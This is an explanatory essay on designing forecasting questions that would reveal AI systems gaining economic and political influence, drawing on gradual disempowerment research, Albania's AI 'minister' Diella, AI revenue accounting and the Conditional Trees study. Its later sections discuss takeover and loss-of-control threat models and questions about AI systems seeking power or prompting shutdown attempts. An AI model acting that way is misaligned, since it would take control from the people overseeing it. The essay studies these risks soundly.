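# Writing forecasting questions that show whether AI systems are gaining political and economic influence

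## What counts as influence and what a forecasting question needs

A forecasting question is a question about the future with written rules for settling the answer. Forecasters assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, and on a set date somebody applies the rules and scores the forecasts. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, lists artificial intelligence among its main subjects. Many questions about AI concern things that laboratories or chipmakers already measure. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned, includes dozens about benchmark scores, computing power and training budgets. Whether AI systems are gaining power over economies and governments is harder to ask about, because nobody publishes a figure for influence and people mean different things by the word.

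### Influence, capability and adoption

In forecasting questions about AI, influence means changing what an economy or a government does, such as which firm wins a contract, who gets a loan, or what ends up in a law. An AI system has influenced a public tender if the contract would have gone to a different bidder without it. Influence differs from capability, which is what a system can do when asked, and from adoption, which is how much people use it. A model that can draft a sound national budget has no influence over budgets if no finance ministry consults it. If every clerk in a ministry uses a model to tidy up letters, adoption is high, but the model may not have changed any decision.

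Usage can also understate influence. If a head of government asks a chatbot one question the night before a cabinet meeting, no usage figure will show it, but that exchange might matter more than a year of using chatbots to edit letters.

*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) measures AI adoption by running an AI-text detector over about 3,000 documents from ten American and Chinese official sources. The detector flagged almost nothing in documents from 2021, before chatbots reached the public. By 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of machine-assisted writing. The strongest American signals came from an army journal and the news pages of the defence research agency DARPA, neither of which is close to policymaking. Releases from the White House science office showed no signal. In China, two of the strongest signals came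 from bodies that make policy, the internet regulator (13% of the text, on average) and the science ministry (11%).

The Chinese figures do not necessarily show influence over policy. A regulator's notice may contain machine-written sentences about a rule that officials settled weeks earlier, and Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that such traces may be better evidence of how bureaucracies produce documents than of what senior policymakers do. Procurement records and official statements, the usual alternatives, capture formal adoption better than daily use.

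### Three possible holders of influence

Suppose a ministry starts using an AI model to rank bids for contracts, and different firms start winning. If officials chose the ranking criteria and the model applies them, the officials have gained influence. If the company behind the model tuned it to favour certain suppliers, the company has gained influence. If the change comes from some tendency in the model that neither the officials nor the company chose, it makes sense to say that the AI system has gained influence. An outside observer would see the same thing in all three cases, a ministry adopting AI and different firms winning its contracts.

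*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI can shift power among people and institutions without acting independently, through surveillance, prediction, persuasion and automated decision support. This can happen even when the technology behaves exactly as its operators intend. A question with "AI" as its grammatical subject may therefore measure the power of a firm or a president. Forecasters may well care about that too, but it is a different worry and calls for different remedies.

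People can also lose control without anyone else gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so disruption alone can take control away. A welfare office whose staff no longer understand the software that computes payments has lost some control over payments, even if no AI system has gained any. The paper adds that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so a minister might keep control while caseworkers lose it. A fall in some measure of human control is therefore weak evidence that AI influence has risen.

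### Why people want early signs

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for watching influence rather than waiting for an obvious disaster. It argues that economies and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because of what people do on purpose, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but perhaps more because institutions need people. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that need has pushed them towards public education and wider political rights. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security services with humans, who can refuse an order. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on what firms produce. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

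If AI replaces the workers, officials and soldiers, that need weakens. The nearest existing comparison is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or other outside revenue and can be less responsive to citizens it does not have to tax. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would be in a similar position, and if machines also staffed its police and army, it would have less to fear from refusal or revolt. Competition drives the process, since firms and countries that keep people involved fall behind those that do not. Losing economic influence also leads to losing political influence, and the reverse, because each kind of power helps its holders gain the other. By the end, people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over economy, culture and state as AI replaces human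 participation step by step.

In the more familiar scenario of a sudden takeover, AI systems jump in capability or turn on their operators together, and quickly outmanoeuvre human institutions. Gradual disempowerment requires neither, and every system involved may be doing what its operator asked. Before a sudden takeover, forecasters might have little to measure except capabilities and misbehaviour in tests. Gradual disempowerment would produce measurable changes along the way in who earns income, who makes decisions and whom governments depend on. These changes would be easy to misread, though. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich in absolute terms and the usual economic figures look excellent while the human share of economic decisions shrinks.

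This is why people want indicators. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the same reason for military AI, where small losses of human control might go unnoticed until people have already ceded authority. Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for this purpose, but they admit that many of the systems they want to measure have no outside reference point.

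Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, so society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so the path may branch or reverse. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* lists other doubts, including that well-behaved advanced AI would help people deal with the problem and that losing influence might not be an existential catastrophe. Jedlička's objection has force. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and stop the process, and answer that pressure on one institution spills over into the others. This explains why resistance would be hard, but not why it would fail everywhere. The objection also strengthens the case for measurement, because if a backlash can reverse the trend,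 extrapolation is a poor guide and a useful indicator has to be able to fall as well as rise.

### The parts of a forecasting question

Metaculus gives "Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021?" as an example of a yes-or-no question. It resolved No because the rate dropped below 5% before the deadline.

- The subject is what the question is about, here the unemployment rate.
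- The event is what has to happen to the subject. Here the rate has to stay above a line.
- The threshold is the line, 5%. A badly placed threshold makes a question worthless. *Best practices for question writing* has the example of whether global investment in AI research would come in under $100 trillion in 2020, on which there was nothing to forecast.
- The place is the United States.
- The period runs through November 2021. Metaculus wants absolute dates, since "in the next ten years" means something different to a reader who arrives in year four.
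- The source is the publication that supplies the answer, in this case presumably official labour statistics. The author has to decide whether the question is about the truth or about what that source will publish. By default Metaculus assumes the truth.
- The resolver is the person, panel, platform or group of voters that applies the rules. On Metaculus only the administrators can do so, and Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* turn away most questions that would cost them more than about 15 minutes.
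- The last part is a rule for what happens if the source disappears. Where the author has not written one, Metaculus administrators try to find a functional equivalent.

Together these rules make up the resolution criteria. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract because two people who read them carefully should have the same understanding of what they are predicting.

Ideas about AI are rarely stated with observable criteria. Turning a vague idea into a question that has them is called operationalization. *AI safety forecasting questions* gives an example using the phrase "automating some fraction of labour". The fraction is the estimated reduction, from all human working hours in 2023, in the hours needed to produce what that work was meant to produce, or close substitutes, in the year the question resolves. By that standard, perhaps 95% of the secretarial work of 1960 has been automated,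 because people now write their own emails instead of dictating letters. This definition gives the phrase a specific meaning, but finding the answer may take a small research project.

Forecasters can check a question with the Clairvoyance Test, which Metaculus credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant who could see the future could say definitively whether its criteria had come true. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" struggles to pass because the clairvoyant could watch everything the system did and still not know what counts as a goal. "Will AI gain influence over the economy?" fails for the same reason, since "influence" is undefined. The usual advice is to replace such a question with several narrow ones about proxy indicators, which are measurable substitutes for what forecasters cannot observe directly.

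### Annulment and wrong answers

Sometimes a question's rules yield no answer. Annulment means cancelling a question without scoring it because its criteria failed or no longer make sense. Metaculus annuls a question when the outcome is clear but the wording doesn't fit it. When nobody can establish what happened, Metaculus resolves the question as "Ambiguous". Forecasters get no score in either case, and Gil (2021) points out in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* that this risk discourages people from taking part.

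A question can also resolve Yes without ambiguity even though the event its writer had in mind did not happen. This is called a false positive resolution. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of a question on whether a government will have nationalized an AI lab by 2024. If the US government took over Ford for reasons related to car manufacturing, the question would resolve Yes because Ford owned a self-driving research division.

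A false negative resolution is the reverse, in which a question resolves No even though the event its author had in mind happened. Gil describes a betting contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the contract accepted confirmation only from the US Department of Defense. The department declined to confirm the launch because it treated the details as a matter of national security, so the contract resolved No.

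Tighter wording would not have helped there, since the contract was already unambiguous. Gil describes a trade-off in which precise criteria leave a resolver little room for favouritism or error, but also little room to follow a question's intent when its wording no longer matches. This trade-off is a serious problem for questions about AI influence, because the governments and companies concerned hold most of the evidence.

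### A first draft: "AI has a say in government"

Albania is a real case to practise on. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella, an AI-generated avatar, to his cabinet. He planned to entrust it with all decisions on public tenders, according to Dawn (2025). Its first speech to parliament included the line that it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025). DW found that Diella was still a smiling figure giving simple answers on the state's online portal. In an undated government notice, the economy minister described AI in procurement as an aim for the autumn of the following year (Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*).

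On November 17, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kalemi, 2026), a report for the public broadcaster on a new procurement model, still called Diella a minister. In his speech at the model's presentation, reproduced in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic system. Diella would oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. According to the agency's summary, humans would still make the decisions.

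A first draft might read: "Will an AI system have a say in government decisions on public tenders in Albania by the end of 2027?"

| Part | What the draft has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "An AI system" | Whether only Diella counts, or any software the procurement agency uses |
| Event | "Have a say" | Which acts count: checking papers, writing specifications, scoring bids, awarding the contract |
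| Threshold | Nothing | How many tenders, or what share of spending |
| Place | Albania | Whether town councils count as well as ministries |
| Period | An end date | A start date |
| Source | Nothing | Whose account settles the matter |
| Resolver | Nothing | Who applies the rules |
| If the source disappears | Nothing | A substitute, or an instruction to annul |

The most serious gap is the undefined "event", because readers could answer the question differently depending on what they count. A reader who goes by titles and promises would say that AI has had influence since September 2025. A reader who looks at who signs the award would expect No as long as the government keeps its promise that humans will make the decisions. A third might think that whoever writes the specifications largely determines who can win, and would answer Yes once the new system is running.

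The missing start date could make the question impossible to resolve even without such an argument. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. The feature already existed, the author had not known, and the question resolved as Ambiguous. The obvious source for resolving the Diella question is the Albanian government, but in fourteen months it has promised both that Diella would make all the decisions on tenders and that humans would. A Yes on any of these readings would still not show whether Diella or the ministers who set its rules had the influence.

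## The case for published economic statistics

The draft question about Diella had no source, no threshold and no resolver. A question about the US unemployment rate already has most of these. A government agency defines unemployment, publishes the rate every month and will continue to do so whether or not anyone is forecasting it. Resolving the question takes a few minutes and leaves little to dispute. Economic statistics are therefore a good place to start looking for early signs of AI influence, even though none of them measures influence directly.

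Repeated publication also lets forecasters learn from their mistakes and check whether they have improved, which they can't do with a one-off event like an avatar joining a cabinet. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about whether they use AI and whether they expect to within six months. TechInformed reports that a working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles the US national accounts, compared the two answers. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter over six months, but it grew by 14%. Their expectations were much closer by late 2025, when over 20% expected to be using AI within six months. In the second quarter of 2026, just over 21% reported using it.

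Standard definitions also make it easy to compare people's expectations. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public about the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected annual GDP growth of 2.5%, compared with a typical medium-run forecast of 2.0%. If AI progressed rapidly, experts expected growth of around 4% and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62% to 55% by 2050. The experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. That kind of disagreement can be settled with economic statistics but not with benchmark scores.

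However, the experts in that study attributed only about half of the fall in labour force participation to AI. The official series will show the whole fall, so somebody will have to estimate AI's share. Studies of youth employment have the same problem. GDP growth is an even worse guide, because Kulveit and colleagues expect it to look healthy while people lose economic influence.

### The metrics that Kulveit and colleagues propose

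Kulveit and colleagues want measures that would capture what GDP misses. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, how much AI systems spend without supervision, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, and how wealth is divided between AI-heavy and human-centric industries. For culture and politics, their suggestions include the share of widely consumed content that humans create, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand it. These research suggestions lack the definitions and sources that a forecasting question needs.

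AI's share of GDP is the statistic closest to being available. The US national accounts have no line item for AI (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*). Statisticians can build a "satellite account" for an activity that cuts across the standard industries, collecting the relevant parts of those industries using the same data and methods as the main accounts. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) lists existing satellite accounts for outdoor recreation, tourism, the digital economy and the marine economy, the last of which came to 1.8% of GDP. An AI account that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) updated every year would suit forecasters well.

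Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, urge statistical agencies to start building a measure of "AI GDP". Their preliminary estimate for the US is about $250 billion in 2025, roughly 0.8% of an economy of around $30 trillion. They also estimate that it is growing by about 2,600% a year in quality-adjusted terms, which count how much AI work the money buys. If the price of a task halves and customers spend the same amount, quality-adjusted output doubles while the dollar figure stays the same. A question on whether AI output will grow tenfold in a year could therefore resolve Yes in quality-adjusted terms and No in dollars.

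Kulveit and colleagues want AI's share of income measured separately from both labour's and capital's, to show how much of the economy's income AI earns in place of people. Neither measure does quite that. A satellite account measures an industry's output, and part of the AI industry's output pays its engineers' salaries, while the rest goes to companies and their investors. A large AI sector could therefore increase its owners' influence without giving AI systems any.

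For now, forecasters have research estimates. BEA's *Digital Economy* page lists at least five AI studies dated between February and July 2026, but they are poor sources for a question about 2028 because nobody has promised to repeat them. In Arora (2026), BEA director Vipin Arora describes statistical agencies as still grappling with several aspects of AI measurement. Public data on the AI buildout are easier to find. For example, the Federal Reserve (2026) uses Korean semiconductor export prices as a proxy for the cost of memory chips. That series might make an easy question, but a chip shortage would raise the price regardless of what the chips were used for.

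It is less clear whether anyone regularly publishes the other two economic metrics. The Census Bureau's 21% figure measures neither, because it is the share of businesses that use AI, whether the AI buys their stock or writes their newsletter.

Unsupervised spending by AI systems is at least an amount of money that somebody could add up, but it is hard to decide which purchases count as unsupervised. A card network might know that software started a payment but not whether a person clicked "approve" first. The company that runs the AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) might know about the click but see only the purchases made through its own product. Someone with complete records would still need a rule for standing permissions. For example, a restaurant owner who tells an agent to reorder flour whenever stocks run low has approved the orders in advance without reviewing each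 one.

The share of major corporate decisions made by AI is harder to measure, because companies don't keep a list of their major decisions. Executives could estimate it in a survey, but they would have to decide for themselves what counts as major and when AI has "primarily" made a decision. If a board accepts a model's recommendation after five minutes, one director might call that a human decision and another might not. Kulveit and colleagues are right that this metric is a closer measure of influence than a GDP share, but it lacks most of the advantages of published statistics.

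### How forecasters have done on economic questions

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025, asks about several quantities of this kind. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024. The median forecast for AI's share of US electricity consumption was 7% in 2030 and 12% in 2040. Both questions have numerical answers, but an hour counts as "assisted" whether the model set a firm's prices or corrected the spelling in an email. Electricity use measures how much computing is done but not what it is used for.

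In late 2024 and early 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress to the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the results. The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks. On a set of machine learning research problems, for example, the median forecast was a score of 1.1 and the outcome was 1.13. They did much worse on the one economic question, the combined annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

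Half of this group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, yet the group still missed by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI looked at two ways the question itself could have misled them.

The first was that people might have read "annualized revenue" as revenue for the whole of 2025, which would have been lower. Of the 33 forecasters who explained their reasoning, nine clearly used annualized revenue, two clearly used the full year, and the other 22 didn't make clear which they used. The survey also gave its starting figures in annualized terms, so anyone who multiplied them by an expected growth rate would have produced an annualized forecast even if they had misread the question.

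The second was that the starting figure was out of date. The survey's figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the three-company total was nearer $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but tripling the newer figure gives $19.2 billion, still far below the outcome. Most of the error came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold in a year. The old starting figure accounts for a few billion dollars of the error, which the organisers could have avoided by giving the date of each figure.

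If a forecasting question relies on a company's own measure, the company can make it unanswerable by dropping that measure. One question in the same survey was whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' persuasion risk from medium to high. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, so the question was never resolved. A statistical agency can drop a series too, but it has less reason than a company to do so because of what the series might show.

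AI Digest ran the exercise again for 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes questions on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and the help AI gives people, with a January 25 deadline for entries. Repeating the revenue question is useful because it will show whether forecasters corrected for the previous year's mistake.

### From a million dollars to three criteria

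None of these questions is about whether AI is making economic decisions. Question EX30 in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) comes closer. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of accuracy on short-range questions) about which events would change their estimate of the risk from AI, and staff turned the answers into questions with resolution criteria. EX30 began as a note about AI autonomously buying goods or services, such as flights or a company's stock, worth more than $1 million a year.

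The note sounds precise because it includes a sum of money, but it does not say whether one system has to spend the million or all of them together. Retailers have long used software that reorders stock automatically, so on a loose reading the answer was probably Yes before anyone asked. The finished question avoids this by dropping the million dollars altogether. It resolves Yes if at least one of three things happens by 2030:

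1. A top executive of a goods-producing, retail or wholesale company with at least $500 million in annual revenue states that AI systems autonomously perform at least 40% of its purchasing functions.
2. A representative survey of the chief executives of S&P 500 companies finds that, on average, AI systems complete 10% of purchasing functions without direct human involvement.
3. AI products designed to make "complex, novel purchasing decisions" autonomously bring in at least $10 billion from sales, or have at least a million users.

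The criteria set a much higher bar than the note did. A company with $500 million in revenue might spend half of it on supplies. If 40% of its purchasing functions meant 40% of that spending, AI would buy $100 million worth of goods a year at one firm, a hundred times the sum in the note. The evidence is also different. The note was about purchases, while the criteria rely on an executive's statement, a survey and the sales of software companies. All three are easier to observe than the purchases, but each can be a poor measure of them. An executive who wants to impress investors can claim 40% with little risk of being contradicted. The makers of purchasing agents could sell $10 billion worth of software to customers who check every order.

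It is hard to tell whether any of the criteria is already met. Checking the first would mean searching the public remarks of executives at thousands of companies. The second can be met only if somebody runs the survey, however much purchasing AI does. The third depends on what a product is "designed" for. The wording favours counting only products built for purchasing, which would make Anthropic's total revenue irrelevant. If general-purpose models also count because people can use them to run agents that shop, the third criterion is already met, since *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

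Superforecasters ranked EX30 only 20th of 23 questions for informativeness, but its subject is more closely related to influence than total AI revenue is. A better version would keep one criterion, probably a survey funded in advance.

### One company, two revenues

A published number can also be ambiguous. In September 2026, several news outlets reported OpenAI's annualized revenue as $70 billion. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* gave a similar figure from a person familiar with what OpenAI had told investors. The $70 billion and $50 billion figures differed because they treated sales through partners differently.

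Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, and the provider keeps $20. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. OpenAI, for certain partner sales, would record only its own share, $80. The profit is the same either way. According to Mills, the $70 billion figure came from an attempt to show investors what OpenAI's revenue would be under Anthropic's method.

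Both methods comply with US accounting rules. The choice depends on whether a company considers itself the principal in the sale, meaning the party that controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna says that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions. Forecasters can't correct for the difference with a standard conversion, because its size varies by company. A source told Axios that switching to the narrower method would cut Anthropic's revenue by 6–10%, whereas the broader method added 40% to OpenAI's.

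A question might ask whether OpenAI's annualized revenue would exceed $60 billion in September 2026, resolving by "credible media reports". A resolver would have answered Yes in September but No in late October. The 2026 AI Digest survey could have the same problem if its wording does not specify a method. The results differ by $20 billion depending on the method, so the choice of method could matter more than most of the differences between forecasters.

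Annualizing adds a second ambiguity, because the result depends on which months get scaled up. Anthropic's figures for 2026 show how much.

| Figure for Anthropic | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, January to June | $16.3 billion | Tully |
| Second-quarter revenue, multiplied by four | $46.4 billion | Calculated from Tully |
| Annualized revenue, as reported in early September | Over $65 billion | Axios |

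All three can be accurate. In a fast-growing company, last month's revenue times twelve is much larger than its revenue over any twelve months so far.

Anthropic's move to the stock market, which began with a public filing in October 2026, makes questions about the company easier to write. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* notes that before the filing, the public had no audited earnings or margins and did not know how much of Anthropic's revenue came from its largest customers. A listed company has to publish quarterly results and audited annual accounts, so a question can name the exact line in an annual report that will settle it. The filing also contained figures relevant to how much other businesses depend on Anthropic. Tully reports that 11,900 businesses were each bringing Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025.

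Audited figures can still be ambiguous, though, because an audit checks whether a company has followed the accounting rules, and those rules allow both ways of counting partner sales. "Profit" is as ambiguous as "revenue". Anthropic lost about $80 billion in the first half of 2026 under standard accounting, mostly because of a change in the value of notes that convert into shares. Excluding that change and some other items, including pay in shares, it made an operating profit of $1.62 billion.

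Forecasters also need to check which figures have been audited. US listing rules require audited annual accounts, but half-year figures in a filing are usually unaudited. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Other figures appear first in the press. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which Bloomberg had reported but the filing did not include. Question writers should therefore name the source document as well as the quantity, and specify whether a later correction changes the answer.

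### More use need not mean less control

Careful wording can solve most of these accounting problems. A more basic objection is that even a perfectly defined measure of AI use would not show who is in control. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many proposed metrics do not separate uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. If everyone used AI to write all their code, the usage figure would be the same whether programmers had lost control of their software or were building things they could never have built alone.

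In the post's example, an artist has power over a picture if she can realise a particular vision. Someone who prompts an image model and picks the best result is acting more like a curator. A commenter adds that a piano, although a machine, greatly extends what a composer can do. The test in both cases is whether people can get the result they had in mind, which sales figures for pianos or image models would not measure.

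This objection means that a rise in AI revenue, assisted working hours or the share of firms using AI is weak evidence of lost human control. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, listing how to tell helpful augmentation from harmful displacement as an open research problem. The post's suggestions include interviewing people who use AI in a given sector, asking them whether they feel disempowered, and testing whether they rubber-stamp AI systems' decisions. These methods would help interpret the statistics, but they take more work than looking up a number and are harder to repeat.

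The best reply is to measure unsupervised use. When an agent buys something and nobody reviews the purchase, a person has at least stopped making that decision. One such purchase means little, because people delegate all the time, and a shop owner who lets an agent reorder flour can cancel the arrangement tomorrow, but a trend would mean more. If the amounts that agents may spend without approval keep rising, and people reverse the agents' choices less and less often, then either the agents have become very good at anticipating what people want or people have stopped checking. In both cases, decisions have passed from people to agents, and the number of firms using AI doesn't measure that.

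A company can also report that humans supervise its AI agents when they do little actual review. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants its models to work as millions of autonomous collaborators on tasks that last for weeks, and that the company warns investors in its filing that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace. A company that requires a manager to approve every purchase would report no unsupervised spending, even if the manager approved a thousand purchases an hour. A useful series would need to record how many purchases each reviewer handles and how many they reject, as well as how much the agents spend.

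## The case for watching for harmful events

Figures on what AI agents spend and how often people overrule them don't by themselves show whether people have lost control, because the agents may be extending people's abilities. Harmful events are easier to interpret. If AI software shut 700,000 people out of their bank accounts for a year, it would clearly not be extending their abilities. Some forecasters therefore put more weight on concrete harms, such as frozen savings, blocked votes, or an AI system that causes so much trouble that its developer tries to switch it off.

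The main evidence for watching for harmful events comes from the study that produced EX30, the question on autonomous purchasing. McCaslin and colleagues also wrote a question about AI systems that keep large numbers of people from their money, the polls, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (CX30), and one about developers who try to shut down an AI system after it seeks power (ZA50). Both scored higher than EX30 on a measure of how much the answer would change people's minds. However, few people supplied the scores, and either question could resolve Yes even if nothing alarming had happened.

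### From interviews to questions

A conditional tree links an event in the distant future to earlier events that would make it more or less likely. McCaslin and colleagues chose human extinction caused by AI by 2100 as the distant event, and defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. In each of the 24 interviews, which lasted about an hour, the participant named events that would most raise their estimate of this risk if they happened by a given year, usually 2030, 2050 and 2070. Participants had to consider each event at least 10% likely. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

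Concrete harms came up in 10 of the 21 expert interviews. The interviews yielded 75 questions, although staff never finished the criteria for some of them. When staff sorted the questions by topic, harm accounted for 20% of the labels, compared with 7% for a set of 265 AI questions from public forecasting platforms. The platform questions were much more often about AI capabilities and investment.

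Rating all 75 questions carefully would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each. Five colleagues who knew the experts' views well picked the questions they thought the experts would value. A shortlist of 13 questions, two of them from Metaculus, then went into a survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question. The superforecasters rated all 13 and later two more of the study's questions. Eleven experts each rated three or six questions chosen at random, so each question got four to six expert ratings.

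The one-minute filter worked badly. For the questions resolving by 2030, the superforecasters' quick ratings barely correlated with their slower ones (0.03). The researchers included EX30 on the shortlist only as a check, drawing it at random from questions that scored in the bottom half with both groups, but the real experts then ranked it second among the 2030 questions. Some of the roughly 60 questions that nobody rated carefully may be better than the ones that reached the survey.

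### How to calculate value of information

Value of information is how much learning the answer to one question is expected to change a forecast on another. Call the early question C and the distant one U. A forecaster supplies three numbers: the probability of C, the probability of U, and the probability of U if C happens. The probability of U if C doesn't happen follows from these. The formula is:

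Value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

D(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10%. She thinks a warning event has a 20% chance of happening, and she would raise her estimate to 30% if it did. If it didn't, she would have to lower it to 5%, because 20% of 30 plus 80% of 5 is 10.

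- If the event happens, her forecast moves from 10% to 30%, and D is 0.154.
- If it doesn't, her forecast moves from 10% to 5%, and D is 0.017.
- Weighting these by their probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017, or about 0.044.

That number means little by itself, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the highest value any question could have for the same person. This is the value of being told outright whether the catastrophe will happen, and it equals the entropy of U:

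Maximum = −P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U))

For a 10% risk, the maximum is 0.325, so the warning event's value is about 14% of the maximum. Dividing by the maximum also lets us compare a question's value between people who estimate the risk differently. No question can have a high raw value for someone who puts the risk at one in a million, because they are already nearly certain.

Rare events score much lower on this measure. If the same warning event had a 1% chance of happening instead of 20%, and would still triple the forecast, its score would drop from 14% to about 0.5%. A dramatic harm that almost certainly won't happen by 2030 therefore makes a poor question by this standard.

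### What the superforecasters and experts valued

The table gives average scores for some of the questions, as a share of the maximum.

| Question | Resolves by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is inadequate (CX50) | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (CX30) | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
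| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (VL30) | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI (ZA50) | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No advanced AI exists that also passes tests of alignment (CX70) | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI buys goods and services autonomously (EX30) | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

CX30 ranked first among the 2030 questions in both groups. Superforecasters found it more than a hundred times as informative as autonomous purchasing, while experts found the two fairly close.

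One superforecaster produced most of CX30's score. This person gave the scenario only a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of the extinction risk this forecaster saw therefore came from cases where CX30 resolves Yes. The formula gives these forecasts a score of 25%, while the other seven superforecasters' scores averaged about 0.5%. Three of those seven would not have changed their extinction forecast, and one would have lowered it.

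McCaslin and colleagues kept the unusual answer in the average because, in so small a group, one person may represent a view that others hold. That is reasonable, but the same forecaster had scored the identically worded question at 1.8% in the one-minute round two months earlier. After correction for the number of comparisons, no difference between questions was statistically significant in either group. The ranking justifies a close look at CX30, but it does not show that it is the best question.

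The scores are also mixed evidence for the view that questions about harms are more informative than questions about trends. The superforecasters' second-highest 2030 question was about revenue, a plain economic trend, although all of them who rated it in the one-minute round gave it zero. The experts cared most about whether anyone would build advanced AI that does what people intend. McCaslin and colleagues' clearest result is that their 2030 questions were on average nine times as informative as popular platform questions with the same horizon (p = 0.025). The popular questions included whether a language model would beat a chess grandmaster, so this result shows that interviewing experts produces more informative questions than picking them by popularity, but not that the best questions are about harm.

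Every score also measures information about extinction, which is a different outcome from influence. Someone who expects AI to take over most of the world's purchasing by 2050 without killing anyone would find EX30 nearly worthless as a sign of extinction but very valuable as a sign of economic influence. The formula would work just as well if U were "AI systems make most large companies' purchasing decisions without review", but the participants answered a question about human extinction. EX30's low score is therefore a weak reason to drop it from a list of influence indicators.

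In August 2024 McCaslin and colleagues opened four of the questions, including CX30 and ZA50, to the public on Metaculus, so more people can now test the ratings. For each question, forecasters there can estimate the risk of extinction assuming a Yes and again assuming a No, which provides the inputs for the formula.

### Five ways to resolve CX30

CX30 began with an expert's idea of a "warning shot" in which AI takes away many people's control over an important administrative matter in their lives, for example by blacklisting them. The finished question resolves Yes if at least one of five events happens in any country by 2030.

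| Harm caused by AI systems | Threshold | Comparison in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen assets | 1% of the population, or assets worth 0.5% of GDP, for a year | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20. Chinese banks froze over $5 billion in 2022 for at least nine months |
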